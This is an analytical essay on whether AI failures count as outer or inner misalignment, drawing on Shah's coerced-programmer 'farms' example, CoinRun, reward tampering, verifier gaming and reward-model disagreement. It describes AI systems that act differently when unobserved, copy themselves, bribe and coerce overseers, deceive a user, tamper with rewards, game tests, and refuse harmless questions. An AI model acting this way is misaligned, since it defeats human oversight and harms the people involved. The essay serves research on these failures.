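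Philosophers have tried to defend the appeal to dispositions, and their arguments bear on which counterfactual to choose for the farms. Simon Blackburn pointed out that a glass on Earth is in some sense disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps a person is likewise disposed to add numbers that are too long for them to grasp. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass can stay the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could handle such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. A "fully informed" programmer raises a mild version of this problem. Telling the programmer about the farms is a small change, but a programmer who could foresee every consequence of a large codebase would be very unlike the people who gave the rewards.

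Jared Warren (2020) looked only at what people reliably do in normal conditions, when they are not drunk, exhausted or drugged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone in such conditions could still mean a function other than addition and be giving wrong answers for that function, unless the definition of "normal" already assumes that the person means addition. Coercion raises a similar problem. A captive may be sober, rested and clear-headed, so we would have to add freedom from threats to the definition to exclude the captive's merges. That addition is sensible, but we would make it because we already believe that coerced merges don't express the programmers' standard.

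Lewis thought that some rules are more natural than others. Adding is the same activity for large and small numbers, while "quadding" switches from one activity to another, so it is a less eligible candidate for what someone intends. This is a reason to reject reward rules such as "reward usefulness until deployment and merges afterwards". It gives no reason to prefer rewarding usefulness over rewarding merges, because neither rule switches partway through.

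If Kripke's sceptic is right, no one means anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke called "insane and intolerable". Shah's argument doesn't depend on anything so drastic. A company could easily decide to reward merges, whereas it is absurd to suppose that a real person meant quaddition. So someone who dismisses Kripke's sceptic can still be unsure which rule the developers were using.

### The same merge under six counterfactuals

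We can now apply specific counterfactuals to the farms example while keeping the actual events fixed. In those events, a captive programmer merges a change that contains only useless print statements. A reward of 1 means approval and 0 means rejection. The behaviour is competent and undesirable in every row, so by Ngo's test the failure is outer if the reward is high and inner if it is low.

| Counterfactual | What we change or ignore | Reward | Verdict |
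|---|---|---|---|
| The actual click under coercion | Leave the reward switched on; the programmer stays captive | 1 | Outer |
| The raters' ordinary criterion | Ignore the click and ask whether the code does what someone requested | 0 | Inner |
| The same raters, free and fully informed | Free the programmers and tell them about the farms | 0 | Inner |
| The same raters, shown only the code | Free the programmers and hide where the code came from | 0 | Inner |
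| The same captives, voting in secret | Keep the farms but remove the threat attached to each vote | 0 | Inner |
| A frozen reward model | Replace the programmers with a network trained on their past merges | Depends on the network | Either |

The secret vote assumes that the captives still judge code as they did before. The reward model is also an addition to Shah's story, in which each merge brings a reward directly. A reward model trained on earlier reviews, with only the code as input, would probably have learned to give useless changes low scores. If the input also showed whether a programmer had merged the change, the model might have learned to reward merging instead, because useful changes and merges always went together in training.

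Most of the rows have the verdict "inner", but that doesn't prove that the failure is inner, because we could get more "outer" verdicts by adding raters whom the AI has spent months persuading or raters who earn a bonus for each merge. Rows that agree here can also differ when the submission changes. Suppose the AI builds the farms but keeps writing useful code. Programmers who see only the code would approve it, and so would anyone applying the ordinary criterion. Free programmers who knew about the farms would presumably refuse to reward it. The failure would then be outer on the code-only counterfactual and inner on the fully informed one.

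The rows differ in another way when the code has a hidden flaw. Suppose a change seems to add the requested feature but also contains a back door that an ordinary reviewer would miss. Programmers who see only the code would approve it, while fully informed programmers would reject it. The verdict under "the ordinary criterion" is unclear, because the phrase could mean either what the programmers are trying to assess or the assessment they would actually make. This ambiguity doesn't show up in the print statement example because any free programmer can see that the print statements are worthless.

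### Is an undefined reward already a faulty one?

A commenter on Shah's post thought that the ambiguity itself shows where the fault lies. The commenter started from a plan by the researcher known as davidad, in which developers first specify a function that scores policies and then find a policy that scores well on it. On one interpretation of the farms, the developers had a well-defined scoring function, based on how people evaluate pull requests in normal circumstances, and only failed to test the AI outside those circumstances. On the other, the scoring function was the physical process of people responding to the AI and clicking the merge button. That function was wrong, and the AI optimised it well enough. The commenter leaned towards the second interpretation, called the scoring function ill-defined, and concluded that the farms are mainly a failure to specify the reward, roughly an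 outer failure.

Shah agreed that the case was ambiguous but replied that the classification depends on how one defines the design objective. This is correct but incomplete, because the commenter's position contains two separate arguments. If the scoring function was the physical process, it gave a fairly definite reward in the farms, and that reward was high, as in the first row of the table. If the scoring function was ill-defined, there may have been no definite reward in the farms, so a high reward can't be what makes the failure outer. The reason would have to be that developers are at fault whenever they leave the reward undefined.

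That second argument is reasonable within a plan that requires a complete scoring function, but it makes the label much less informative. Nearly every system that learns from human judgements has some strange situation for which nobody has defined the reward, so nearly all of them would have an outer fault before doing anything wrong. InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting would count as an outer failure whatever the labellers would have thought of it. The label would describe how thoroughly the developers had defined the reward and would no longer help to explain a particular behaviour.

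In 2022, Shah and colleagues told a story called "the superhuman hacker", about an AI that bribes people to click "merge". It got the opposite label, goal misgeneralization. The AI learns that its overseers will shut it down if it behaves catastrophically, so it breaks into other computers to run copies of itself only once it is confident that they won't notice. People who try to stop the copies find their bank accounts emptied. By the time the AI starts offering bribes, the contents of the pull requests no longer matter. Shah and colleagues called the story quite implausible as written, but they knew of no concrete technical reason that ruled out such a catastrophe.

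The hacker story resembles the farms, but its reward comes from a model trained on programmers' comparisons of pull requests. Programmers merge the pull requests that are good enough, but merging doesn't produce the reward. If the developers left this process running after the AI started paying bribes, the reward model would score the worthless code, and a bribed merge would earn nothing by itself. So the counterfactual that most clearly makes the farms an outer failure could well make the hacker story an inner one. This makes the two labels easier to reconcile than they first appear, although the reward model's score for such code would still be an extrapolation.

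### Grounds for choosing a counterfactual

One way to choose the counterfactual is by the designers' intentions. They wanted useful code and treated merges as evidence of it, so they would surely deny that a coerced merge deserved a reward, which makes the farms an inner failure. But if we always interpret the reward according to what the designers wanted, the design objective becomes the same as the ideal objective, and no failure can count as outer misalignment. Cursor's engineers never wanted Composer to make broken tool calls on purpose, so by this method their reward was already sound, yet they solved the problem by changing it.

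A more careful version uses the rewards actually given in training and consults the designers' intentions only where there are none. That handles Composer correctly, because its broken calls occurred in training. But someone must still decide which intentions count. OpenAI's overall aim for InstructGPT suggests that the shoplifting advice deserved a low reward, while its instructions to labellers, which put helpfulness first, suggest that the advice might have deserved a high one. For a design objective, the instructions seem the better guide, since the developers used them to build the system. But they are general rules, which someone must interpret in each new case.

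We could instead ignore intentions and follow the causal process that delivered the reward. In the farms, a merge triggers the reward, so the failure is outer. Engineers can inspect this process, and the approach avoids Kripke's problem about mistakes because a careless merge is one of the things the process rewards. But a capable AI can seize almost any physical process, and every such failure would then count as outer, including the tampering that Ngo put in a separate category. It is also unclear what counts as part of the process. During training it included programmers who could say no, so someone could reasonably argue that a system of captives is a different process, even though the same button triggers the reward.

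Stalnaker's account suggests asking what the classification is for, since a speaker's purpose helps determine which possible world is relevant. Cursor still trains Composer on users' reactions after release. A developer in that position needs to know about the actual click, because it may soon become a real reward and train the next version to get more clicks in the same way. For that purpose, it is less urgent to know what the programmers would have said if they had been free, since no one will train on it.

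A developer designing the review process needs a different comparison, between what free programmers approve when they see only the code and what they approve when they also know how the AI produced it. When the AI writes useful code in the farms, the reward falls from 1 to 0 once the programmers learn about the captives. The developer can learn from that difference what information the reviewers need, whichever of the two labels the failure gets.

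## Why does CoinRun, whose reward is a program, mostly avoid the problem?

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges saws, enemies and chasms to reach a coin. Code gives out the reward, with no reviewers involved. Shah observed that people who discuss the game choose a counterfactual without noticing. They can do so for three largely unrelated reasons, and for many other programmatic rewards at least one of these reasons doesn't hold.

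### The experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. Touching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the level, and everything else earned 0. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. The researchers then put the coin at a random reachable spot in each level and ran the agent without retraining it. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

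The researchers estimated how often an agent that couldn't see coins would bump into them by chance. Their agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, which suggests that it didn't ignore coins completely. They also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Moving it in only 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and moving it more often helped further. The reward for running past a coin in the middle of a level had been counterfactual until these levels were added to training. The game then computed it like any other reward, so nobody had to decide what it should be.

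Finding out what the agent had learned took more work. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic seemed to value the end wall. To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, the researchers made it permeable. An agent aiming for the wall would stop there or come back to it. This one ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, and the critic to value the wall.

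All this investigation was about the goal the agent had learned. The researchers ran no experiment to find out what reward the agent "would have" received for skipping a coin, because the code gives 0.

### What makes the verdict easy

In Ngo's test, competent and undesirable behaviour that earns a low reward is inner misalignment. Three conditions make it possible to fill in the low reward for CoinRun without an argument:

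- **The code covers the new levels.** The coin is worth 10 wherever it lies, so a level with a moved coin already has a reward.
- **The code runs there as it did in training.** The agent can only move around the level, and its moves don't alter the reward.
- **The output matches what people think the designers wanted.** Nearly everyone takes the point of the game to be getting the coin.

In CoinRun's original levels, a rule that rewards reaching the last column would have produced the same numbers as the actual rule, so the training record alone can't distinguish them. But someone wrote the actual rule in code before training began, so people who disagree about what it implies for a new level can run it and check. This leaves little room for the kind of doubt that Kripke's sceptic raises.

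The code gives a definite reward, but someone still has to interpret it. In Keys and Chests, another game from the same experiments, an agent earned reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, and keys outnumbered chests two to one in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It could still open that chest later, so the detour might only delay the reward. Training discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a delay of 100 steps cuts the value of a chest by about 10%. Sometimes the agent lost more, because it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory display. People could disagree about whether a 10% loss is "low".

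### Situations the code doesn't cover

CoinRun's reward applies only to objects inside the game. If the trained agent controlled a robot in a real corridor with a euro on the floor, the game's code would give no reward for anything the robot did. Someone would have to write a new program that recognised coins through a camera, and decide whether it should count foreign coins or chocolate ones. After this kind of move from simulation to the real world, which Ngo worried about, a programmatic reward is no better defined than a human one.

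Programs that score language models can cover a much wider range of inputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short teaching example, a function that saves the model's code and a set of tests in a temporary folder and runs the tests. It returns 1 if the test program exits successfully and 0 if it doesn't or takes longer than three seconds. Every possible answer therefore has a reward. A sonnet gets 0 because it isn't working code, and so does a correct program that needs four seconds. Training on checks like this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* as the dominant way to scale up the reasoning of language models.

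However, that function covers only one task at a time. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train coding agents to fix problems in whole software repositories. Each task has a problem statement, a repository and its own verifier, which is a program that inspects the final state of the repository and returns 0 or 1. Until someone supplies a verifier for a new task, no program determines what reward the agent would have received on it, and two engineers might write verifiers that disagree.

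Even a prepared task can have small gaps. If the machine running the agent crashes, LEGO-RL gives that run no weight in training, rather than a reward of 0. The reward the run would have earned on a working machine is counterfactual, but this is harmless because everyone agrees on what a working machine is.

### Code that the agent can change

An agent that can interfere with its reward can make the question ambiguous again, even if the reward is a program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. Two tiles on the grid hold the reward settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and each flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on it. At the start the settings are the wrong way round. They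 become correct if the agent visits the square that represents the user. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will instead get both settings to +1 and push everything into the goal area. For one diamond and two rocks, the possible scores are:

| Settings | Each diamond | Each rock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designers want | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| At the start | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| After tampering | +1 | +1 | 3 |

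Each row is a definite program. Under the altered settings, the result scores 3, the highest possible score, so the failure looks outer. Under the settings that the designers want, the same result scores −1, so the failure looks inner. Under the original settings, it scores 1 out of a possible 2, which is hard to call high or low. What the code would have given therefore depends on which version of the code is meant.

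Ngo dealt with this by putting tampering in a separate category, but people then need a way to recognise it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary description of the environment isn't enough, because in it, stepping on a settings tile is a move like any other. Someone has to designate part of the environment as the reward function and specify how the agent mustn't influence it, such as by walking around the user to avoid a correction.

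An agent can also leave the reward code unchanged and interfere with the information it receives. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its camera shows no dirt, and it covers the camera. The code runs as written and gives a high reward. People could disagree about whether this is the reward for a dirty room or the reward for a black image. On the second interpretation, the code has never scored the dirty room.

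CoinRun avoids these problems because its agent can't reach the code, but some games are less secure. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable enough agent could in principle use it to set its own score.

Language models that write code often work in the same environment as the files used to grade them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a task called Countdown-Code, in which a model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target but can also edit the test file. The experiment measures reward hacking as the gap between the reward the model obtains and a "gold" reward, which comes from running its solution against the original tests. The gold reward is what the solution would have earned if the model had left the tests alone. This counterfactual reward can be calculated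 because someone kept a copy of the original file. The feedback of Shah's programmers can't be calculated this way, because there is no copy of them from before the farms.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent with a counterfactual built into its objective. It pursues the reward function that would have been in force if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. Under that policy the settings would have become correct, so the agent collects diamonds whatever the settings actually are. The designers settle the ambiguity in advance by choosing the harmless policy. The agent must still predict how the user would have behaved, which it can learn to do if people's responses follow stable patterns in both real and imagined cases.

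### Code that rewards the wrong thing

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, the reward was as definite as in CoinRun, and the agent didn't tamper with it. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how its researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, where designers add rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. The extra rewards changed which strategy was best.

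CoastRunners is also easy to classify, although its code doesn't match the intention. The behaviour is bad and the reward is high, so the failure is outer. It also happened during training, so the high score was recorded. A mismatch between code and intention makes a failure hard to classify only when people disagree about what the intention was.

CoinRun isn't completely free of this problem. The game's documentation, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, gives the goal as collecting "the coin at the far right of the level". In a level with the coin in the middle, nothing fits that description. The coin might be what matters and its position incidental, or the coin might only mark the finish, in which case an agent that ignores a misplaced coin and finishes the level has done nothing wrong. Hardly anyone interprets the game the second way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic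 Risks* (2025) calls the goal correctly specified, since the agent gets a reward if and only if it collects the coin. This is a sensible reading, but it relies on inferring what the designers wanted from the code, and the same inference would have been wrong in CoastRunners.

Maze II, a second maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removes the agreement altogether. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems".

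The reward for reaching a yellow line doesn't determine whether the agent was right to choose the yellow gem, because several rules fit that reward. The choice was right if the rule was to reward yellow things and wrong if it was to reward lines. If only yellow lines count, both objects are worth 0 and the agent lost nothing by choosing the gem. Whoever programs the test maze can attach a reward to either object, and the code will then give a definite score, but the programmer will have decided what the original reward was supposed to determine.

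In their later maze experiments, Brown and Young avoid the problem by not grading the agents. Most of their test mazes contain no object the agent was ever rewarded for reaching, and they describe the agent's preferences without calling its choices right or wrong. Their agents preferred shape to colour, the reverse of what happened in Maze II. So such agents don't reliably choose the gem, and that choice isn't evidence of what the designers meant.

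Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) state the agreement as an assumption in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They study a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in one corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the corner goal can do badly on the cheese goal. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, ignoring the cheese in 2% of training levels lowers the average reward by at most 0.02. They prove that training that only gets within 0.02 of the best possible average could therefore produce a mouse that heads for the corner. They propose training on more of the distinguishing levels, which requires a reward that is reliable there. They assume such a reward, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in these rare cases.

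### Passing the tests without doing the task

For language models that learn from checkable rewards, most of the difficulty is now in meeting this last condition. The short function from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, checks only the test program's exit signal, so a submission that immediately ends the program with a success signal earns a reward of 1 without passing a single test. Helff and colleagues list forced early termination among the tricks models have already used to get a passing score.

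A check can also be too lenient without any such interference. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model has to produce a string of twelve digits, each a 1 or a 2, but the reward depends only on the last two. The other ten can each be either digit, so 1,024 strings earn full reward, though only one is correct.

Helff and colleagues found models exploiting this kind of gap in logic puzzles. The models saw descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and had to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some listed the eastbound trains by name instead. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether the answer labelled each train correctly. To detect the shortcut, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, which breaks a list of old names but not a real rule. They counted no shortcuts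 for GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. They then trained two copies of a model that differed only in the verifier. The copy trained with the original verifier increasingly learned to use the shortcut, while the copy whose verifier renamed the trains did not. The results cover only one family of puzzles, but the training comparison is good evidence that the verifier caused the behaviour. The puzzle also explicitly asks for a rule, so a list is clearly not what the designers wanted.

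Reward programs for real software can have flaws that nobody knows about. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects. An attacking model tried to write patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. The tests were the same both times, so the reward for each patch was fixed before anyone wrote it, but nobody knew about the flaws until a model found them. Shah's complaint that we "do not know" the missing rewards can therefore apply to a program too. But the program already determines those rewards, so nobody has to choose a counterfactual to define them.

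Rajan also checked data that had trained a real coding agent. Its developers had kept only attempts that passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Of 873 such attempts, 169 gave a different answer from the reference fix in a case that the bug report described. A language model reviewed these and judged 60 of them wrong, or 6.9% of all 873 attempts. One of the wrong patches checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. The model judged another 91 harmless, and in 15 of those the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did. No person labelled any of the cases. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 but marked another 32 as wrong.

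Tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. Some of its tests require details that the instructions never mention, so correct work fails, and others check so little that incomplete work passes.

Sometimes an agent gets an acceptable result in a way its developers object to. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that coding agents in training found published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to repair and used them to write their patches. The tests passed, and the repaired software may well have worked, which would satisfy someone who only wanted the bugs fixed. The developers objected because they wanted the agents to work out the repairs from the bug reports, and the reward was the same either way.

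The closest real comparison with Shah's story comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 pull requests by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how inconsistent their decisions were. The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already merged, which they reviewed without knowing who wrote them. Some of the rejected AI changes didn't work, and others were just badly written. The models couldn't respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't have produced acceptable code. So test results are consistent, but maintainers would often decide differently,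 and maintainers free to use their own judgment don't always agree with each other.

Suppose Shah's AI had been rewarded for passing tests instead of for merges, and a free programmer had written the tests for each feature request. A change that only added print statements would fail the tests and earn 0, even if captives merged it. The failure would be inner, and nobody would need to imagine what the captives would do if they were free. But new requests need new tests. If the captives had to write those too, the AI could force them to write tests that any change would pass, and the same print statements would earn 1. The reward program would still run exactly as written, but the dispute would now be about whether tests written by captives should count.

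## Can the answer be found by asking the raters or running the reward model afterwards?

When a system misbehaves, its developers can often go back to the people and networks that supplied its rewards. Another commenter on Shah's post, *Pop quiz*, objected that "we often do know" what reward a system would have received, because we can query the reward function, the reward model or the human labellers. Rerunning a programmed reward function works well for cases like CoinRun. Human labellers and reward models will also answer almost any query, but their answer may not be the one that training would have produced.

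### Two sets of instructions for the labellers

InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting is a fairer test of the objection than the farms, because nobody has to imagine captives. The advice is one paragraph long and suggests switching bar codes and bribing an employee, among other things. OpenAI could easily show it to a labeller now. Shah and colleagues left the verdict open because the labellers were told to put helpfulness first and their rewards were probably noisy.

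Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that OpenAI later reversed these priorities, putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations "since this is what we really care about". The researchers hadn't used that order in training because it would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. They were still exploring when a model should refuse a request, and worried that it might learn to refuse innocent ones too.

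The evaluation instructions list "promoting illegal activity" as a harm. They allow a labeller to favour a slightly more harmful answer if it is much more helpful and outside high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice. Shoplifting tips would hardly count as slightly harmful, so a labeller following these instructions would probably have preferred a refusal. The same labeller had a good reason to prefer the tips under the training instructions, so the two verdicts could differ even if the labeller's opinion of theft never changed.

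The training instructions are the obvious choice for working out what reward InstructGPT would have received in training. But OpenAI kept revising its instructions throughout the project, and labellers could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. A labeller who met the shoplifting question might have asked there what to do, and the reward would then have depended on a reply that no researcher ever wrote.

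### What else changes when the question comes later

During training, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, so an answer's rank depended on the other answers. The shoplifting tips might have ranked above gibberish but below a polite refusal. If someone now shows a labeller only the tips and asks whether they are good, the labeller judges them alone instead of ranking them against other answers.

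A later labeller may also know more than the original labellers, who couldn't see how customers would use an answer. OpenAI at first asked them to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The shoplifting advice has since been published as an example of a safety failure, so a later labeller may judge it with information that OpenAI chose to leave out of training.

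The raters may also be different people. OpenAI selected its training labellers partly for their ability to recognise sensitive material, then hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. On ordinary requests, the second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did. OpenAI also divided its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. New labellers are therefore reasonable substitutes on average. But the screening might matter for cases such as a request for help with theft, and these averages don't isolate such cases.

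Finally, the system may have changed what people would answer. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user called Alice. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call because she doesn't want to get sick. The scheduler tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch the virus, and she agrees to the restaurant. If its developers then ask Alice whether the booking was a good one, she may well say yes, though she would have said no an hour earlier. Deception alone is enough to make her answer unreliable, and she wouldn't know that anything was wrong with it.

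### How much raters disagree

Even if a later query reproduced all the original circumstances, two labellers could answer it differently. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To save money, the researchers usually had only one person label each comparison.

That average doesn't show how labellers would have divided over the shoplifting advice. If they always had to choose between two answers, agreement of about 73% could arise because they split roughly 84 to 16 on every comparison, or because they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 55%. If the shoplifting question was one of the evenly split comparisons, the reward would have depended on which labeller got the task.

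Raters also often disagree in more recent studies. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people gave each comparison one of four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of comparisons, where random guessing would give 6.25%, and all three differed on 8.29%, where random guessing would give 37.5%. Two raters picked at random would therefore agree about 57% of the time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each item and were unanimous on about a quarter of the items. These results show that a single recorded verdict is often one of several that the same process could have produced. They don't show that raters have become less consistent since InstructGPT, because the tasks and scales differ.

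People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" (73.9%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%). With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. But if people's preferences change this often within three days, an answer given years later can't establish what a particular labeller would have clicked during training.

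One explanation is carelessness, in which case asking more carefully would help. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) defends the more troubling explanation that many responses in labelling tasks don't express a genuine preference, and that people give them because the task requires an answer. This differs from disagreement between people with different values, who each prefer something. The low repeat rate for "slightly better" fits both explanations. If the second is right, Shah's word "choose" is more accurate than "don't know" for these cases, because the labeller has no preference to discover until somebody asks.

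The commenter could reply that we should ask many labellers and report how they divide. This is a sensible improvement, and it is close to what a reward model learns. In the standard method, the probability that a labeller prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If 60% of labellers would prefer the shoplifting tips to a refusal, a reward model that captured this perfectly would score the tips higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If only 40% would, it would score them lower by the same amount. So the difference in reward is still defined when verdicts are noisy, but a modest change in who answers or what instructions they follow can reverse its sign.

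### Running the saved network

InstructGPT's rewards came from a reward model. If OpenAI still has that model, it can run it on the shoplifting question and the advice, without relying on the labellers' moods or memories. The resulting score is the reward that training would have given that answer, apart from a separate penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the language model.

Deciding whether the number is high or low takes more care. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that training on comparisons leaves part of the score undetermined. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

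$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

fits the comparisons equally well for any choice of $C(x)$, because the added amount cancels out when two answers to the same prompt compete. OpenAI shifted its scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero, but a single shift can't correct a different offset for every prompt. A score of 2 for the shoplifting tips could therefore be good or bad. The useful query is whether the tips outscore some other answer to the same question, and someone has to choose that answer. Against a refusal, the result bears on harmlessness. Against a vaguer set of tips, it bears mostly on how much detail the network favours.

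The reward model's score for text unlike anything in its training data is also an extrapolation, and it may not match what any labeller would have said.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) demonstrated this with a reward that everyone can check. They trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earned 1 for covering a goal square and 0 otherwise. The network learned from the true rewards, which is easier than learning from human opinions. Each training example had one goal, and the network's output closely matched the true reward. But it had learned a different rule, which was to output 0 if a goal was still visible after the agent's move and 1 if none was. The two rules agree when there is one goal, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

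The researchers then tested the network on made-up situations that were absent from its training. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1, although the true reward was 0. With two goals and the agent standing on one, the output was close to 0, although the true reward was 1. With many goals, it was strongly negative. Running this network to find out what reward the agent "would have" received in these situations would have given a clear but wrong answer.

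Michaud and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the video game Seaquest, where the network relied on the on-screen score. Its predictions became much noisier when they removed it. In the two-goal world, agents trained with the faulty grid reward still performed almost as well as agents trained with the true one. Bad scores mislead anyone who uses them to classify behaviour, even when training on them doesn't produce bad behaviour.

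### When reward models disagree

Researchers usually have no true reward to check against for human preferences, so they train several reward models on the same data and see whether the models agree. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which affects the network's initial values and the sample of text it learns from. They then turned each language model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. That gave 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and judging whether a summary is faithful to its source.

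On familiar data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, so any of them would have seemed a good record of what the labellers wanted. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% for the Reddit summaries, 69.2% for helpfulness and 91.3% for faithfulness, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and used one reward model to choose the best. Reward models trained from a different original network scored the chosen answers significantly lower. Given 16 candidates, two reward models from different original networks gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time, for both the Reddit and the helpfulness tasks and at every size. A harmless offset can't explain this, because it would shift all 16 scores equally. Disagreement also grew as the researchers trained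 a language model to earn high scores from one of the reward models.

These were answers to ordinary requests, much closer to the training data than human farms or even shoplifting tips. To score the farms accurately, a reward model would have to generalize much further from its training data. Even if several reward models agreed on a score, it could still be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question but that every reward model in a group scored highly. The models had all learned the same mistake, which limits what developers can gain from combining them.

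Later work finds variation even when only minor details of training differ. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread could be the harmless offset, since the example involves only one answer to one prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring performance on a benchmark of choices between answers. Across five random seeds, overall results varied by only about 0.011, but results on the part that tests subtle preferences varied by 0.072. Reward models therefore seem stable on clear cases and much less stable on close ones, where human raters also waver.

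*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared reward-model scores with average human ratings and found a correlation of 0.33 over the full set of responses. In subsets selected for disagreement between raters, the correlation ranged from about 0.34 down to roughly zero. When people are divided, a reward model may not even be a good guide to their average opinion.

Two reward models sometimes score the same behaviour in opposite ways. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that a reward model for harmlessness gave high scores to language models that refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model penalised the same refusals. Only the first was used to train those language models, so its scores are the ones that count for them. Someone who used the second to reconstruct the reward for a situation missing from training would have reached the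 opposite conclusion.

These errors aren't always random. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that reward models trained to prefer harmful advice in eight areas, including medicine, finance and home safety, also preferred harmful answers to general questions outside those areas, while a control trained on benign pairs did not. InstructGPT's reward model could have carried over a preference in a similar way. After thousands of comparisons in which the more informative answer won, it might have favoured informative shoplifting tips even if no labeller had ever approved any.

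The result of a query can also depend on how the answer is worded. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for rewordings that keep an answer's meaning but reverse a reward model's originally correct preference. Because the search looks for the worst wording, it doesn't measure how often ordinary paraphrases reverse a preference. Still, a score for InstructGPT's exact paragraph may not hold for another paragraph with the same tips.

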